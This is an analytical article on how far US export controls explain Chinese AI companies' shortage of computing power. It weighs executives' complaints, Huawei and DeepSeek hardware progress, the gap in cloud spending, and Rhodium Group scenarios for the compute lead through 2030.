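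The people who run Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July 2024, blaming bans on advanced chips, TIME reported. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Executives may exaggerate to excuse slow products or to seek state help, but buyers pay several times the American price for smuggled servers, which supports the complaint.

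Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 4 million chips in 2027, a very generous figure, and still put the total computing power of its output at 2% of Nvidia's.

Those who think the controls are failing argue that a six-month gap between models is short for a country with a small fraction of the compute, and that it has not widened as the compute gap has. They can also point to progress on Chinese hardware. Meituan, a delivery company, reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's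 Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argued in 2025 that controls could at best slow such efforts.

Model quality is a weak test of the controls, however, because a laboratory can concentrate scarce chips on one training run and then lack the capacity to serve customers or try other ideas. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Free models and low prices may explain this as much as a shortage of chips does, but the gap is large for companies whose models are only six months behind. Progress on Ascend chips is better evidence that the controls are failing. If V5 matches models trained on Nvidia chips, it will show that China can train frontier models without them, but not that it can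 make enough chips to meet demand.

Some of the shortage would exist without the controls. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. Goldman Sachs projected that five American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to Heffernan. That ratio of 7.5 is not far below the estimated ratio of 9 to 12 in new compute, so spending alone could account for most of the gap. But the controls may have caused part of the difference in spending, because the Chinese companies might have invested far more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. Liang's remark supports that explanation for DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it. The explanation is less convincing for smaller laboratories that must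 release new models to raise money.

Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that stricter enforcement would widen the American lead in compute at first, but that by 2030 the lead would depend heavily on how fast China expands its state-subsidised chip production. If the United States closes off smuggling and rental and withdraws its H200 licences, its lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese output grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if output grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and shrinks to 5 or 3 times by 2030.
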